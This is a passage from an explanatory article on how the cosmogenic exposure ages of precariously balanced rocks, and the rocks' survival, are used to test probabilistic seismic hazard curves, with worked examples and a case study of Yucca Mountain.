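Suppose a sample contains 170,000 atoms of beryllium-10 per gram at a site where P is 8 atoms per gram per year. Dividing the concentration by P gives an age of about 21,000 years. If the quartz inherited 10,000 of those atoms, the age falls to 20,000 years. If nearby rock also blocks a fifth of the cosmic rays, S is 0.8 and the age rises to 25,000 years. Weathering removes the outermost grains, which hold the most beryllium-10. If the surface has lost 2.5 mm every thousand years, the age rises again to about 26,500 years.

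These corrections can be fairly small at a well-chosen site. In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020) checked them for former sea stacks that now stand on dry land in central California. In rock that waves are cutting today, they measured inheritance equal to about 7% of the average concentration in their samples. They estimated that correcting for erosion would raise the ages by about 9%. Before each sampled surface was exposed, a block of average size would have shielded it from about 93% of cosmic rays.

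### Why a balanced rock looks older than it is

A boulder that emerges slowly from soil needs a much larger correction, because soil blocks cosmic rays only partly. In soil of typical density, beryllium-10 production falls to about 37% of its surface value at a depth of 0.9 m, and to 14% at 1.8 m. The boulder therefore accumulates beryllium-10 for thousands of years before any of it reaches the surface.

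If the ground falls steadily at a speed v, each point on the boulder emerges with as much beryllium-10 as it would have gained at the surface in a time of 0.9 m / v. At 0.1 mm a year, that time is 9,000 years. If the contact between boulder and pedestal emerged 10,000 years ago, a sample from it would appear to be 19,000 years old.

The table shows the apparent ages for a 2-m-tall boulder whose contact emerged 10,000 years ago. The calculation leaves out radioactive decay and shielding by the boulder.

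| Speed at which the ground fell | Apparent age at the contact | Apparent age at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mm a year | 28,000 years | 68,000 years |
| 0.1 mm a year | 19,000 years | 39,000 years |
| 0.5 mm a year | 11,800 years | 15,800 years |
| 1 mm a year | 10,900 years | 12,900 years |

The fragility age is 10,000 years in every row. Finding it takes more than one sample, but two can be enough if one comes from the top and the other from the contact. At 0.1 mm a year, the top appears 20,000 years older than the contact because the ground took that long to fall 2 m. Dividing 2 m by 20,000 years gives the rate at which the ground fell. That rate is used to calculate the 9,000 years to subtract from the contact's apparent age, which leaves the fragility age.

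Balco, Purvance and Rood (2011), in *Exposure dating of precariously balanced rocks*, developed this principle into a full method. They sample several points down a rock and its pedestal. A computer model calculates how much beryllium-10 each point should contain for a given rate and timing of exhumation, the rock's emergence from the ground, including what was produced before, during and after exhumation. The researchers adjust the rate and timing until the calculated concentrations fit the measured ones, and the best fit gives the fragility age. Their example, a rock in southern California, had been fragile for 18,700 ± 2,600 years.

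The rock's own shielding is complicated because an overhang blocks cosmic rays from some directions and not others. In *Testing seismic hazard models with Be-10 exposure ages for precariously balanced rocks*, Rood, Anooshehpoor and colleagues (2012) explain that the method accounts for this with a three-dimensional model of each rock, built from photographs. They considered the results of earlier cosmogenic studies ambiguous because those studies had not accounted for exhumation or this shielding.

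The pilot study *Precariously Balanced Rock (PBR) Exhumation and Exposure Age Constraints for Seismic Hazard* provides direct evidence that exhumation matters. It used ten samples from six balanced rocks at four sites along 110 km of the San Andreas fault. The pedestals consistently had younger apparent ages than the rocks on top of them, as expected if the ground level around both had gradually dropped.

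Balco's method still depends on an unobserved history of the ground. If soil washed away, built up again and washed away again, it could have supported a boulder for part of the time that the model counts the boulder as fragile. More samples can show whether a simple history fits the data, but several histories may fit about equally well.

### Rocks that keep getting more fragile

A rock can keep changing after its base has emerged. The New Zealand study *Age constraints on unstable landforms at a near fault site* describes how weathering wears away the sides of an outcrop until the top breaks off and becomes a balanced rock, which then grows more precarious. Such a rock became free before it became as fragile as it is today.

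How much a rock's fragility has changed depends on how fast the rock erodes. Stirling, Zondervan and colleagues (2009), in *Age constraints for precarious rocks in a humid-temperate environment*, measured beryllium-10 in 11 samples of schist and silcrete from central Otago, New Zealand. The results imply that rock surfaces there lose about 5 mm every thousand years.

With that loss from the top and both sides, a block now 2 m tall and 0.6 m wide would have been 0.7 m wide 10,000 years ago. It would have begun to rock at 0.34 g then and at 0.38 g another 10,000 years earlier, compared with 0.3 g today. The Californian sea stacks erode about half as fast, so a block of the same size there would have taken 20,000 years to go from 0.34 g to 0.3 g. Assuming today's fragility for the whole period overstates the evidence in both places, but more so in Otago.

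### What a doubled age does to the evidence

In the earlier example, a fault produces a large earthquake every 200 years, and the median peak acceleration from these earthquakes at a nearby site is 0.3 g. Shaking there exceeds 0.8 g about once every 3,900 years on average.

According to this site's hazard curve, a rock that topples whenever shaking exceeds 0.8 g has about an 8% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Analysts commonly reject a curve if the rock's chance of survival is below 5%, so they would not reject this one. But if a geologist has mistakenly dated the rock to 20,000 years, doubling the age squares the probability of survival, which falls to 0.6%, and the analyst wrongly rejects the curve.

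The error is smaller when expressed as shaking. With the correct age, the analyst could reject this curve only if the rock would topple at about 0.76 g or less, and doubling the age raises that limit to 0.93 g, about a fifth higher. Modest errors in age therefore matter much less than they might seem to. Rood and colleagues (2020) found that an uncertainty of about 11% in their rocks' age had only a small effect on the hazard curves.

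Many rocks have no measured age. Studies in southern California have commonly assumed 10,000 years for these, which is close to the minimum that Bell's team found. But in *Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2023) used beryllium-10 measurements to model the ages of 20 balanced rocks and got results from about 1,000 to about 50,000 years. So 10,000 years is not a safe minimum for every rock, because it would overstate the youngest rock's age by a factor of ten. For the oldest rock, it would leave out four-fifths of the time that the rock has been fragile.

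Some surveys assume even less specific ages. USGS's *Remote survey of fragile geologic features* (2023) assumed that all the inland features it covered in Oregon were "sufficiently old". This may be reasonable for a first search, but a hazard test needs better evidence of age.

A feature doesn't need an exact age to test the shaking from one known earthquake, because it only has to be older than that earthquake. Stirling and Pratt (2025), in *Evaluating the New Zealand National Seismic Hazard Model 2022*, hope to use some New Zealand features this way. From field observations, they tentatively conclude that these features predate the last great earthquake on the Hikurangi subduction zone, which happened less than 1,000 years ago.

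### One age for a site, or one for each rock?

Dating is laborious, but a few dates could serve for a whole region if a single change in climate exposed its rocks, because they would then share a fragility age. The pilot study along the San Andreas found preliminary ages between 16,000 and 23,000 years, which suggested that the wet climate at the end of the last ice age, or rapid erosion as that period ended, had uncovered the rocks.

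Those ages were based on simplified shielding corrections and the assumption that exhumation was fast. The later range of 1,000 to 50,000 years is hard to reconcile with a single regional age. There is a stronger case for assigning one age to all the rocks at a single site. In 2020, Rood's team gave all seven of their sea-stack rocks the same age because the surfaces around individual rocks had a similar spread of ages to those across the whole site.

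Even there, the assumption of a shared age is weakest for the most fragile rock, which usually provides the tightest limit on the hazard. As a rock becomes more fragile, weaker shaking is enough to topple it, so some of the most fragile rocks standing today may have reached that state only recently.

*A simple evolutionary model for fragile geologic features* (Arrowsmith, 2022) compares balanced rocks becoming more fragile to fruit ripening. In its computer model, each rock starts with its own toppling angle, α, which shrinks at a rate that differs between rocks. An earthquake topples every rock whose α is below a threshold. The model then gives those rocks new starting values, and α keeps shrinking. The rocks have different histories even though they have all experienced the same earthquakes. Arrowsmith notes that the model doesn't solve the problem of dating the rocks.

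*Evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features* reports a proposal to treat fragility ages as random quantities instead of assuming that all features share a common age. The proposal was made at a workshop on fragile features held by the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) in September 2019. The workshop programme includes a talk by Mike Oskin and Veronica Prush on a probabilistic approach to dating (SCEC, 2019).

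How an analyst treats uncertainty in a rock's fragility age can change the result of a test considerably, even for one rock. Suppose that shaking strong enough to topple the rock occurs once in 5,000 years on average, and that its fragility age is equally likely to be 5,000 or 35,000 years. The average age is 20,000 years, and a rock of that age would have only a 2% chance of surviving. But the chance is 37% if the rock is young and 0.1% if it is old, so the average chance is about 18%. An analyst who used only the average age would reject a hazard curve that is compatible with the rock still standing.

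## How does a rock's survival test a calculated hazard?

To test a hazard curve, seismologists assume it is correct and calculate the chance that a particular rock would still be standing. If that chance is very small, the rock's survival is evidence against the curve.

In the simplest case, suppose that each large earthquake on a nearby fault independently has an even chance of toppling a rock. The rock then has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving two earthquakes and a 1 in 128 chance, or below 1%, of surviving seven.

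The American Scientist article applies this reasoning to the boulders near Palmdale. If a large earthquake strikes there every 200 years on average, a boulder that has stood for 10,000 years has been through about 50 of them. If each earthquake had an even chance of toppling it, the chance that it would still be standing is about one in a thousand trillion. That chance rises to about 0.5% if each earthquake had a 1 in 10 chance of toppling it, and to 61% if each had a 1 in 100 chance. So if the boulders have been through 50 large earthquakes, most of those earthquakes probably shook the ground much less than it takes to topple them.

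### Adding up the ways a rock can fall

In this example every earthquake is equally strong. Baker and colleagues use the full range of shaking in the hazard curve instead. For each level of shaking, they multiply the annual rate at which it occurs by the probability that it topples the rock, which comes from the fragility function. The sum is the annual probability of toppling:

p = Σ (annual rate of shaking at level i) × (probability of toppling at level i)

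The annual rate of shaking within a band is the hazard curve's rate at the band's lower end minus its rate at the upper end. Suppose a hypothetical rock has a fragility age of 20,000 years, and the hazard curve for its site gives an annual rate of 0.0026 for shaking above 0.2 g, 0.0006 above 0.4 g and 0.0001 above 0.7 g. Shaking below 0.2 g is too weak to topple the rock.

| Peak ground acceleration | Annual rate | Probability of toppling | Contribution to p | Share of p |
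|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 g | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 g | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 54% |
| Above 0.7 g | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 32% |

The contributions add up to p = 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600 per year. A real calculation works the same way but uses many narrow bands.

The rock's chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. If each year is independent of the others, its chance of surviving T years is:

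P(survival) = (1 − p)^T

The invented rock's chance of survival is 0.99972 to the power of 20,000, or about 0.4%. If the hazard curve were right, only about one such rock in 270 would still be standing.

When p is small, (1 − p)^T is almost exactly e^(−pT), the form that Rood and colleagues used in 2020. The product pT, here 5.6, is the number of times we would expect shaking to topple the rock during the whole period if someone put it back up after each fall.

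### How far the hazard would have to fall

Baker and colleagues then ask how much lower the hazard would have to be for the rock to have a reasonable chance of surviving. They multiply every rate on the curve by the same factor, which changes p by that factor too. The factor that gives a 5% chance of survival is:

scale factor = (1 − 0.05^(1/T)) / p

For the invented rock, the top line is 0.00015, so the scale factor is 0.00015 / 0.00028, or about 0.53. The hazard curve would have to drop by almost half for the rock to have a 5% chance of still standing today.

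The scaled curve is the highest curve of that shape that the test would not reject. The true hazard could be far below it, so the scaled curve is not a corrected estimate of the hazard.

The factor applies to the whole curve, but the rock provides evidence about only part of it. More than half of the invented rock's risk of toppling comes from shaking between 0.4 and 0.7 g. This range contributes more than stronger shaking because it is five times as common, even though the rock would usually survive a single episode of it.

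Baker and colleagues find the median of the shaking levels that would topple the feature, weighting each level by its contribution to p. They plot the median at its rate on the scaled curve and call this point the unexceeded ground motion. For the invented rock, the lowest band contributes 14% of p and the middle band brings the total to 68%, so the median lies in the middle band. It is about 0.6 g if the contribution is spread evenly across the band. The original curve has a rate of about 1 in 6,000 per year at 0.6 g. Scaling reduces this to about 1 in 11,000, which is the rate of the unexceeded ground motion.

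They also mark the range of shaking that accounts for the middle half of p, which for the invented rock is about 0.46 g to just over 0.7 g. The rock is poor evidence about much stronger shaking. If 0.9 g would almost certainly topple it, its survival can't show whether the hazard curve gives the right relative frequency of 0.9 g and 3 g shaking.

The unexceeded ground motion is usually lower than the level that has a 50% chance of toppling the feature, because weaker shaking is much more common. The two levels are nearly equal for a brittle feature that goes from safe to broken over a narrow range of shaking.

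This point depends on the slope of the original hazard curve, not its height. Doubling every rate for the invented site would double p and halve the scale factor, giving the same scaled curve. On a steeper curve, strong shaking is rarer relative to weak shaking, so the unexceeded ground motion moves to a weaker level and a higher rate.

Before this method, researchers took the level of shaking that had a 95% chance of destroying a feature and plotted it at a rate of one divided by the feature's age. This is a useful rough check, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed chance of survival. Even if shaking certain to topple a rock occurred on average once in the rock's fragility age, the rock would have a 37% chance of surviving that long. The old and new methods gave similar points for the two Yucca Mountain features that Baker and colleagues compared.

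### What can 20,000 years without a fall rule out?

The same formula gives a general limit on the rate of an event that has not happened. Setting (1 − p)^T equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/T) ≈ −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

If the annual probability of an event were higher than about 3/T, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none in T years. For the invented rock, the limit is 3/20,000, or 0.00015 per year. The middle band of shaking reaches this limit by itself, so adding the other two bands puts the hazard curve above it.

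Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives 0 to 3/n as a 95% confidence interval for the rate of an event that never occurs in a sample of n. If none of the 300 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its rate could be as high as 1 in 100. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula for other confidence levels. For a standing rock, the limit would be about 2.3/T at 90% confidence and 4.6/T at 99%.

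These are upper limits, and treating them as estimates can overstate the true rate. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule when they assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a rock that has stood for 20,000 years gives a limit of 3/20,000 a year whether its true rate of toppling is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million a year.

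For a rock, 3/T limits the rate of toppling, and the fragility function is needed to convert that into a limit on the rate of shaking. If shaking above some level were certain to topple the invented rock, such shaking could occur no more than about once in 6,700 years. If it had only a 30% chance of toppling the rock, the limit would be once in 2,000 years.

Even a rock that is certain to fall has to be very old to test very low rates. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million per year takes about 3 million years of survival. No balanced boulder described so far is nearly that old, although the 12.8-million-year-old cavities at Yucca Mountain are old enough.

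### When one measure of shaking is not enough

The invented rock's chance of toppling depends only on peak acceleration. A real balanced rock's chance also depends on how long the main push lasts, which the ratio of peak ground velocity to peak ground acceleration (PGV/PGA) roughly measures. Separate hazard curves for acceleration and velocity don't show how often a given acceleration and a given velocity occur together.

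Baker and colleagues fill this gap with earthquake magnitude. Using recordings from rock sites within 20 km of earthquakes, they fitted a formula for the average ratio of peak acceleration to peak velocity, in units of 1/s, at magnitude M:

average of ln(PGA/PGV) = 6.08 − 0.534M − 0.074(M − 6.07)²

Individual recordings scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 0.49. For a peak velocity of 30 cm/s, the formula gives a typical peak acceleration of about 0.54 g in a magnitude 6 earthquake, but only about 0.30 g in a magnitude 7. At the same peak velocity, the larger earthquake is therefore generally less likely to topple a rock. This is consistent with the earlier finding that longer pushes are more dangerous, because that finding compares motions with the same peak acceleration.

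Hazard programs can also calculate the probability that earthquakes of each magnitude caused a given level of shaking, a step known as deaggregation. Baker and colleagues used these probabilities to average the rock's chance of toppling across all magnitudes. Rood and colleagues worked from acceleration instead. They used a model of the velocity that accompanies each acceleration to calculate the rate of each pair of acceleration and velocity, multiplied each rate by the chance of toppling, and added up the results.

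Suppose two-thirds of the shaking between 0.4 and 0.7 g at the invented site comes from moderate earthquakes with short pushes, which have a 10% chance of toppling the rock. The other third comes from large earthquakes with long pushes, which have a 70% chance. The average is 30%, as in the table. The rock's chance of surviving 20,000 years would fall from 0.4% to 0.007% if large earthquakes caused all the shaking in that band, and rise to 2.7% if moderate ones did. The hazard curve for peak acceleration is the same in all three cases.

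Baker and colleagues assume that scaling the hazard curve leaves this mix of magnitudes unchanged. That may be wrong if the analyst made the curve too high by overestimating how often large earthquakes occur. Correcting that error would change the mix as well as the rates.

### A rock that used to be sturdier

A rock that erosion has gradually made more fragile had a different p in the past. Its chance of survival is then the product of its chances for each year:

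P(survival) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

Suppose the invented rock was sturdier for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 years. During those years, shaking in the three bands had a 0%, 8% and 60% chance of toppling it, so p was 0.0001 instead of 0.00028. Its chance of surviving the whole period rises from 0.4% to 2.2%, and the scale factor rises from 0.53 to 0.79. The test still rejects the hazard curve, but the curve now has to drop by only about a fifth. The strongest band's share of the risk also rises, from 32% to 39%, because weaker shaking could rarely have toppled the rock in its sturdier years.

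Baker and colleagues tried several such histories for a rock at Yucca Mountain nicknamed Matt-cubed. In two of them, the rock emerged 200,000 years ago as part of a solid cliff, when a peak velocity of about 500 cm/s would have had an even chance of bringing it down. They took this figure from cliffs shattered by underground nuclear explosions. Erosion then gradually lowered the velocity needed to today's 20 cm/s. The two histories differed in how quickly the rock weakened at first, but gave almost the same unexceeded ground motion.

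In the other two, the rock suddenly became as fragile as it is now, 70,000 years ago in one and 15,000 years ago in the other. The shorter history gave a weaker limit, as expected. The gradual histories shifted the unexceeded ground motion towards stronger shaking, as in the invented example. So for this rock, the exact path of erosion mattered less than its age and whether it weakened gradually or suddenly. Baker and colleagues caution that other features may behave differently.

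### Several rocks at one site

A second standing rock strengthens the evidence, but usually by less than an independent observation would, because both rocks have been through the same earthquakes. If the site happened to avoid strong shaking for 20,000 years, both were more likely to survive. If the invented rock had an identical neighbour, squaring the 0.4% chance of survival to get 0.0014% would therefore understate the chance that both survived.

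The right calculation starts with the chance that each level of shaking topples at least one of the two rocks. If the rocks respond independently to a given level, this chance is 4%, 51% and 99% for the three bands. The annual probability of losing at least one rock is then 0.00043, and the chance that both survive is about 0.017%. That is still strong evidence against the calculated hazard, but squaring the survival chance for one rock gives a figure about twelve times too small. If the two rocks always fell in exactly the same shaking, the chance that both survive would remain 0.4%, because the second rock would add no evidence.

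Researchers have handled this problem in different ways. Baker and colleagues tested each feature separately. They noted that the roughly 100 features at Yucca Mountain together make the hazard curve even less believable than any one of them does, but judged that a joint calculation might not be worth the effort there. In 2020, Rood and colleagues studied seven rocks at one site and used only the most fragile to reject hazard curves. They considered rejecting only curves inconsistent with two rocks, which would have given some protection against an error in one rock's data, but the sturdier rock would then have set the limit. In 2024, Rood and colleagues used the joint probability that all five of their rocks at Lovejoy Buttes survived.

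### When fifty earthquakes count as one

The coin-flip calculation assumes that each earthquake has an independent chance of toppling the rock. In *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Anderson and Brune consider the opposite extreme, in which a fault ruptures in exactly the same way every time and always shakes a given site equally hard. A rock there either falls in the first earthquake or never falls. If there is a 50% chance that this shaking is strong enough to topple the rock, its chance of surviving 50 earthquakes is also 50%.

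Real faults are somewhere in between. Each rupture is different, but the waves reach a site through the same rocks every time, and the ground beneath it responds in much the same way. Ground-motion models don't usually separate these repeating effects from those that change between earthquakes. Researchers estimate the spread of shaking mainly from how it varied between places in a small number of well-recorded earthquakes. A standard hazard analysis then assumes that shaking at one place varies by the same amount over time, which is known as the ergodic assumption.

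Anderson and Brune consider a site 15 km from a fault that produces only magnitude 8 earthquakes. Peak acceleration at the site averages 0.36 g, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.43, so one earthquake has about a 5% chance of exceeding 0.72 g. For a rock that topples at 0.72 g, the chance of surviving 50 earthquakes then depends only on how the analyst treats this spread. If each earthquake's shaking is a new draw from the distribution, the rock has a 6% chance of surviving. If the shaking is the same every time, the chance is 95%.

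They suspected that the part of the spread that actually varies from one large earthquake to the next has a standard deviation below 0.15, but acknowledged that the evidence was conflicting. If they are right, a surviving rock may contradict a hazard curve even when the curve uses the correct average shaking and earthquake rate.

Modellers can treat the repeating effects as epistemic uncertainty, with each possible size of the effect as a separate branch of the logic tree. Rood and colleagues did this in their 2020 study. They argued that it makes no sense to use evidence from a single site to test curves based on the ergodic assumption.

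### Rejecting branches or reweighting them

Testing only a logic tree's weighted mean hazard curve can mislead. Suppose the tree for the invented site has three equally weighted branches. One is the full hazard curve used so far, and the others have half and a quarter of its rates. The mean curve has 58% of the full curve's rates, which would give the rock a 3.8% chance of survival, so an analyst would reject that curve. But the three branches give the rock chances of 0.4%, 6% and 25%, which average 10%.

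The two results differ because the chance of survival falls exponentially as the hazard rises, so the high branch lowers the chance calculated from the mean curve more than it lowers the average of the chances calculated from each curve. Anderson and Brune explain that the chance of survival over the whole period should be calculated for each curve first and then averaged.

Rood and colleagues (2020) tested every hazard curve separately. They drew 20,000 equally weighted curves from their logic tree and calculated the rock's chance of survival under each. They gave zero weight to curves that implied a chance below 5%, then scaled up the remaining weights to add up to 1 again. This is more accurate than applying one scale factor to the mean, because each curve keeps its own shape. To allow for uncertainty about the rock itself, they repeated this with nine combinations of fragility and age.

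Bayesian updating, which Rood and colleagues used in 2024, multiplies each branch's weight by the rock's chance of survival under that branch, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It does not need a cut-off. The two methods give quite different weights for the invented site.

| Branch | Original weight | Chance of survival | Weight after rejection | Weight after Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
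| Full hazard | 33% | 0.4% | 0% | 1% |
| Half hazard | 33% | 6% | 50% | 20% |
| Quarter hazard | 33% | 25% | 50% | 79% |

Both methods practically eliminate the full hazard. Rejection leaves the other two branches with equal weight, even though the rock was four times as likely to survive under the lower one. It also has a sharp cutoff, so a branch loses all its weight if it gives the rock a 4.9% chance of survival but keeps all of it at 5.1%. Bayesian updating uses the evidence better in both respects. The mean hazard falls to 38% of the full curve after rejection and 31% after updating.

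However, updating is more sensitive than rejection to which branches are in the tree, because it always raises the weight of a lower-hazard branch relative to a higher-hazard one. If an analyst added a fourth equally weighted branch with a tenth of the full hazard, updating would give it 65% of the weight, compared with 33% after rejection. A branch with no earthquakes would fit the rock best. The original weights, which reflect fault slip rates and other independent evidence, have to keep such branches from getting too much weight.

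A second difficulty, which Rood and colleagues raised in 2020, is that each hazard curve combines choices from many parts of the tree. Suppose a tree has two slip rates for a fault and two ground-motion models, all equally weighted, and the higher option in each pair doubles the hazard. One of the four combinations then has the full hazard, two have half of it, and one has a quarter. After updating, the high slip rate has 6% of the weight among the branches with the stronger ground-motion model, but 20% among those with the weaker one. Yet the analysts probably chose the slip rates from studies of the fault, without considering ground motion.

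The rock is evidence that the slip rate and ground-motion model together give too high a hazard, but it can't show which is responsible. The new weights reflect that ambiguity, not a mathematical error, so modellers shouldn't simply copy them back into the logic tree. Rood and colleagues recommend that experts examine the branches that lost weight and look for a common cause. The experts might conclude that the existing models are inadequate and that the tree needs new ones.

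### What the 5% threshold means

The 5% threshold is a convention from statistical hypothesis testing. Baker and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary and note that 1% or 10% could also be used. For the invented rock, the scale factor would be 0.82 with a threshold of 1%, 0.53 with 5% and 0.41 with 10%. The full hazard fails at all three thresholds. The choice of threshold does change the result for the branch with half the hazard, which passes at 1% and 5% but fails at 10%.

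The probability that a rock survives if a hazard curve is correct differs from the probability that the curve is correct given that the rock survived. The second probability also depends on how plausible the curve was to begin with and on what the alternatives are, so a survival chance below 5% does not mean that the curve has less than a 5% chance of being right. For example, the branch with half the hazard gives the rock a 6% chance of survival, but its weight after updating is 20%. If experts had originally given 90% of the weight to the full hazard and 5% to each of the other two branches, the full hazard would still have 18% after updating, despite the rock's 0.4% chance of surviving under it.

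Baker and colleagues apply the 5% threshold to one feature at a time, so it also does not mean that 5% of a site's original rocks are still standing. Nobody knows how many similar features once stood nearby. Geologists can test only the rocks that remain, which introduces a bias.

### Why passing the test does not confirm a model

A hazard curve can pass this test because it is accurate, because it is too low, or because the rock is too young or too sturdy to show that the curve is too high. The survival of a boulder with a fragility age of 15,000 years is grounds for rejecting a curve only if the curve implies toppling more often than about once in 5,000 years. Suppose a curve implies toppling once in 10,000 years and the true rate is once in 100,000. Under the curve, the boulder would have a 22% chance of survival, so the curve would pass even though it overstates the rate tenfold.

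This matters most where strong earthquakes are rare. *New Methods for Analyzing Precariously Balanced Rocks in the Eastern U.S.* describes an effort to apply Baker and colleagues' method to 47 balanced rocks in the north-eastern United States. *Use of Precariously Balanced Rocks to Constrain Postglacial Earthquake Magnitudes* (Stirling and Pratt, 2026) examines 13 of New England's glacial boulders, which have been in place for 13,000 to 18,000 years. The boulders appear consistent with the national hazard model, because the model implies that shaking strong enough to topple them should occur only on timescales longer than they have been in place.

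Studies at active plate boundaries, by contrast, have implied large reductions in the estimated hazard. The New England model may be more accurate, but Stirling and Pratt suggest that the boulders there may instead be too young to reveal the same problems.

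## What did rocks and rock cavities show at Yucca Mountain?

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic tuff in the Nevada desert, about 160 km north-west of Las Vegas. The US Department of Energy planned to bury up to 70,000 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel and other high-level radioactive waste there, in tunnels about 300 m below the surface. The department's 1998 hazard analysis estimated that the site could, very rarely, shake so violently that the department funded a five-year research programme to find out whether such shaking was possible. Researchers checked the analysis against the strength of the rock, the mountain's balanced rocks, and gas cavities that formed 12.8 million years ago.

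### Why the repository needed such rare shaking

The regulations for Yucca Mountain required the department to consider any event with more than 1 chance in 10,000 of occurring in 10,000 years. That is a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, according to *Supplemental Earthquake Ground Motion Input for a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008), a technical report for the repository project.

Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* that such a rate is less extreme than it may seem for a mountain only about 10 million years old, because large earthquakes there are rare. The main faults nearby produce an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7 only about once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. Shaking with a rate of 1 in a million per year is therefore the level that about 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 of those earthquakes would reach or exceed at the site.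 For a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, the proportion is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to shaking a little over three standard deviations above the median.

The 1998 analysis took three years and was the most complex of its kind at the time. Stamatakos (2017), in *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis*, describes how six teams of geologists and seismologists each built a logic tree for the faults, while seven other experts estimated the shaking that each possible earthquake would cause. The analysts gave the six teams equal weight, and did the same for the seven experts. The mean hazard curves gave these values for a reference outcrop of hard rock:

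| Annual rate | Peak ground acceleration | Peak ground velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

Velocities at the depth of the tunnels would be about a sixth lower.

No instrument has recorded shaking close to the values in the bottom row. In 2010, Anderson searched a collection of more than 100,000 recordings for the strongest shaking. Only one had a peak acceleration above 2 g, a 2.4 g record from a 1985 earthquake in Canada, and the highest velocity was 3.2 m/s, from the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. A 2008 earthquake in Japan, which the survey left out, produced a vertical acceleration of 4 g.

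The lack of such recordings is weak evidence by itself, because few instruments have been close to a large earthquake. But most seismologists also thought rock is too weak to transmit the strongest shaking listed in the table.

The values are so high partly because the analysts used lognormal distributions with no upper limit. A few branches of the logic tree with very high hazard also raise the mean well above most of the other branches. At a rate of about 1 in a million per year, the mean curve is already above the 85th percentile.

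In 2003 the department set up a committee, chaired by the seismologist Thomas Hanks, to investigate. The resulting Extreme Ground Motions programme received $1 million a year for five years. The committee didn't expect any single piece of evidence to settle the matter, so it supported about a dozen lines of research, from rock mechanics to counting boulders.

### How hard can the mountain shake?

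Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) looked for a physical limit on ground motion by simulating an almost worst-case earthquake on the Solitario Canyon fault, about 1 km from the repository site. Hanks and colleagues explain that measurements suggested the fault was close to slipping, so the team started the simulation with about as much stress as friction could hold. They let friction fall to a small fraction of its original value once the fault began to move, which released nearly all of that stress.

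The simulated rupture started 10 km down and ran up towards the repository faster than shear waves travel through the rock, so the waves arrived almost together. The team calculated the shaking at the tunnels twice, first for elastic rock, which always springs back, and then for rock that deforms permanently under too much stress.

| Behaviour of the rock | Horizontal peak velocity | Vertical peak velocity |
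|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 4.3 m/s | 5.8 m/s |
| Yielding | 3.6 m/s | 4.3 m/s |

The simulated fault slipped 15 m, more than twice the largest slip known from any earthquake of the same type, in which one side of a fault drops relative to the other. Such a slip would leave a step in the ground that would last for millions of years in the Nevada desert, and geologists have found nothing like it near the mountain.

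Even so, the 3.6 m/s maximum is approximate. The most extreme friction values that the team considered possible would have raised the velocities by about a third. On the other hand, simplifications in the model probably made the shaking too strong. The simulation was two-dimensional, and a simpler version of the same earthquake produced only about 0.6 times the velocity when run in three dimensions instead of two. Allowing pores to collapse in a weak, porous layer of tuff below the repository reduced the vertical velocity to 3.1 m/s but hardly changed the horizontal velocity.

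Other modellers reproduced simplified versions of the calculation with their own programs, so a programming error is unlikely, but this agreement doesn't show that the physics is right. Walter Silva, a seismologist who advised the repository project, objected that nobody had tested the model against recordings of a real earthquake.

The 1998 mean curve reaches the 3.6 m/s limit at a rate of about 3 in 10 million per year, so the limit rules out the curve's values at lower rates. The median curve stays below the limit down to a rate of 1 in 100 million per year. By this test, about half of the ground-motion models in the analysis gave physically possible results.

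The limit is too high to affect the design of most structures. The 2,500-year shaking in California's building codes is far below it. At Yucca Mountain, even the 1-in-a-million shaking that engineers consider for a nuclear power plant would be about 2.5 m/s at tunnel depth, which is below the limit. The limit also applies only to this site, because it depends on the local fault, stress and rock.

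### What happens if analysts cut off the tail?

A simpler way to remove extreme values is to ignore any shaking more than two or three standard deviations above the median, as analysts often do. Baker and colleagues called such cut-offs arbitrary, citing a 2004 paper by Bommer and colleagues on the difficulty of setting upper bounds.

But the choice of cut-off largely determines the limit on shaking. Hanks and colleagues built a simple model of large earthquakes on the two main faults, in which peak velocity at the tunnels has a median of 0.125 m/s and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.70. Cutting the distribution off at two standard deviations above the median would limit the shaking to 0.5 m/s, at three to 1.0 m/s, and at four to 2.1 m/s.

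They also checked whether the distribution of recorded shaking has an upper cutoff. Recorded peak velocities followed the lognormal distribution up to at least three standard deviations above the median. But most of the records far above the median were of fairly weak shaking that was still much stronger than predicted. There are too few records of very strong shaking to show the shape of the distribution's upper tail for such shaking.

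Stamatakos and two colleagues analysed aftershocks of the Chi-Chi earthquake and found fewer very large accelerations than a lognormal distribution predicts. A different formula for the distribution's upper tail fitted better and gave considerably lower accelerations at very low exceedance rates. This supports changing the shape of the tail, at least for those aftershocks, but it doesn't justify cutting the tail off at a fixed number of standard deviations.

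### Cavities with 12.8 million years of evidence

The gas cavities, or lithophysae, take up 10% to 30% of the layers that contain them and greatly weaken the rock. About 85% of the waste tunnels would run through one such layer, so the evidence comes from the depth that matters most for the repository.

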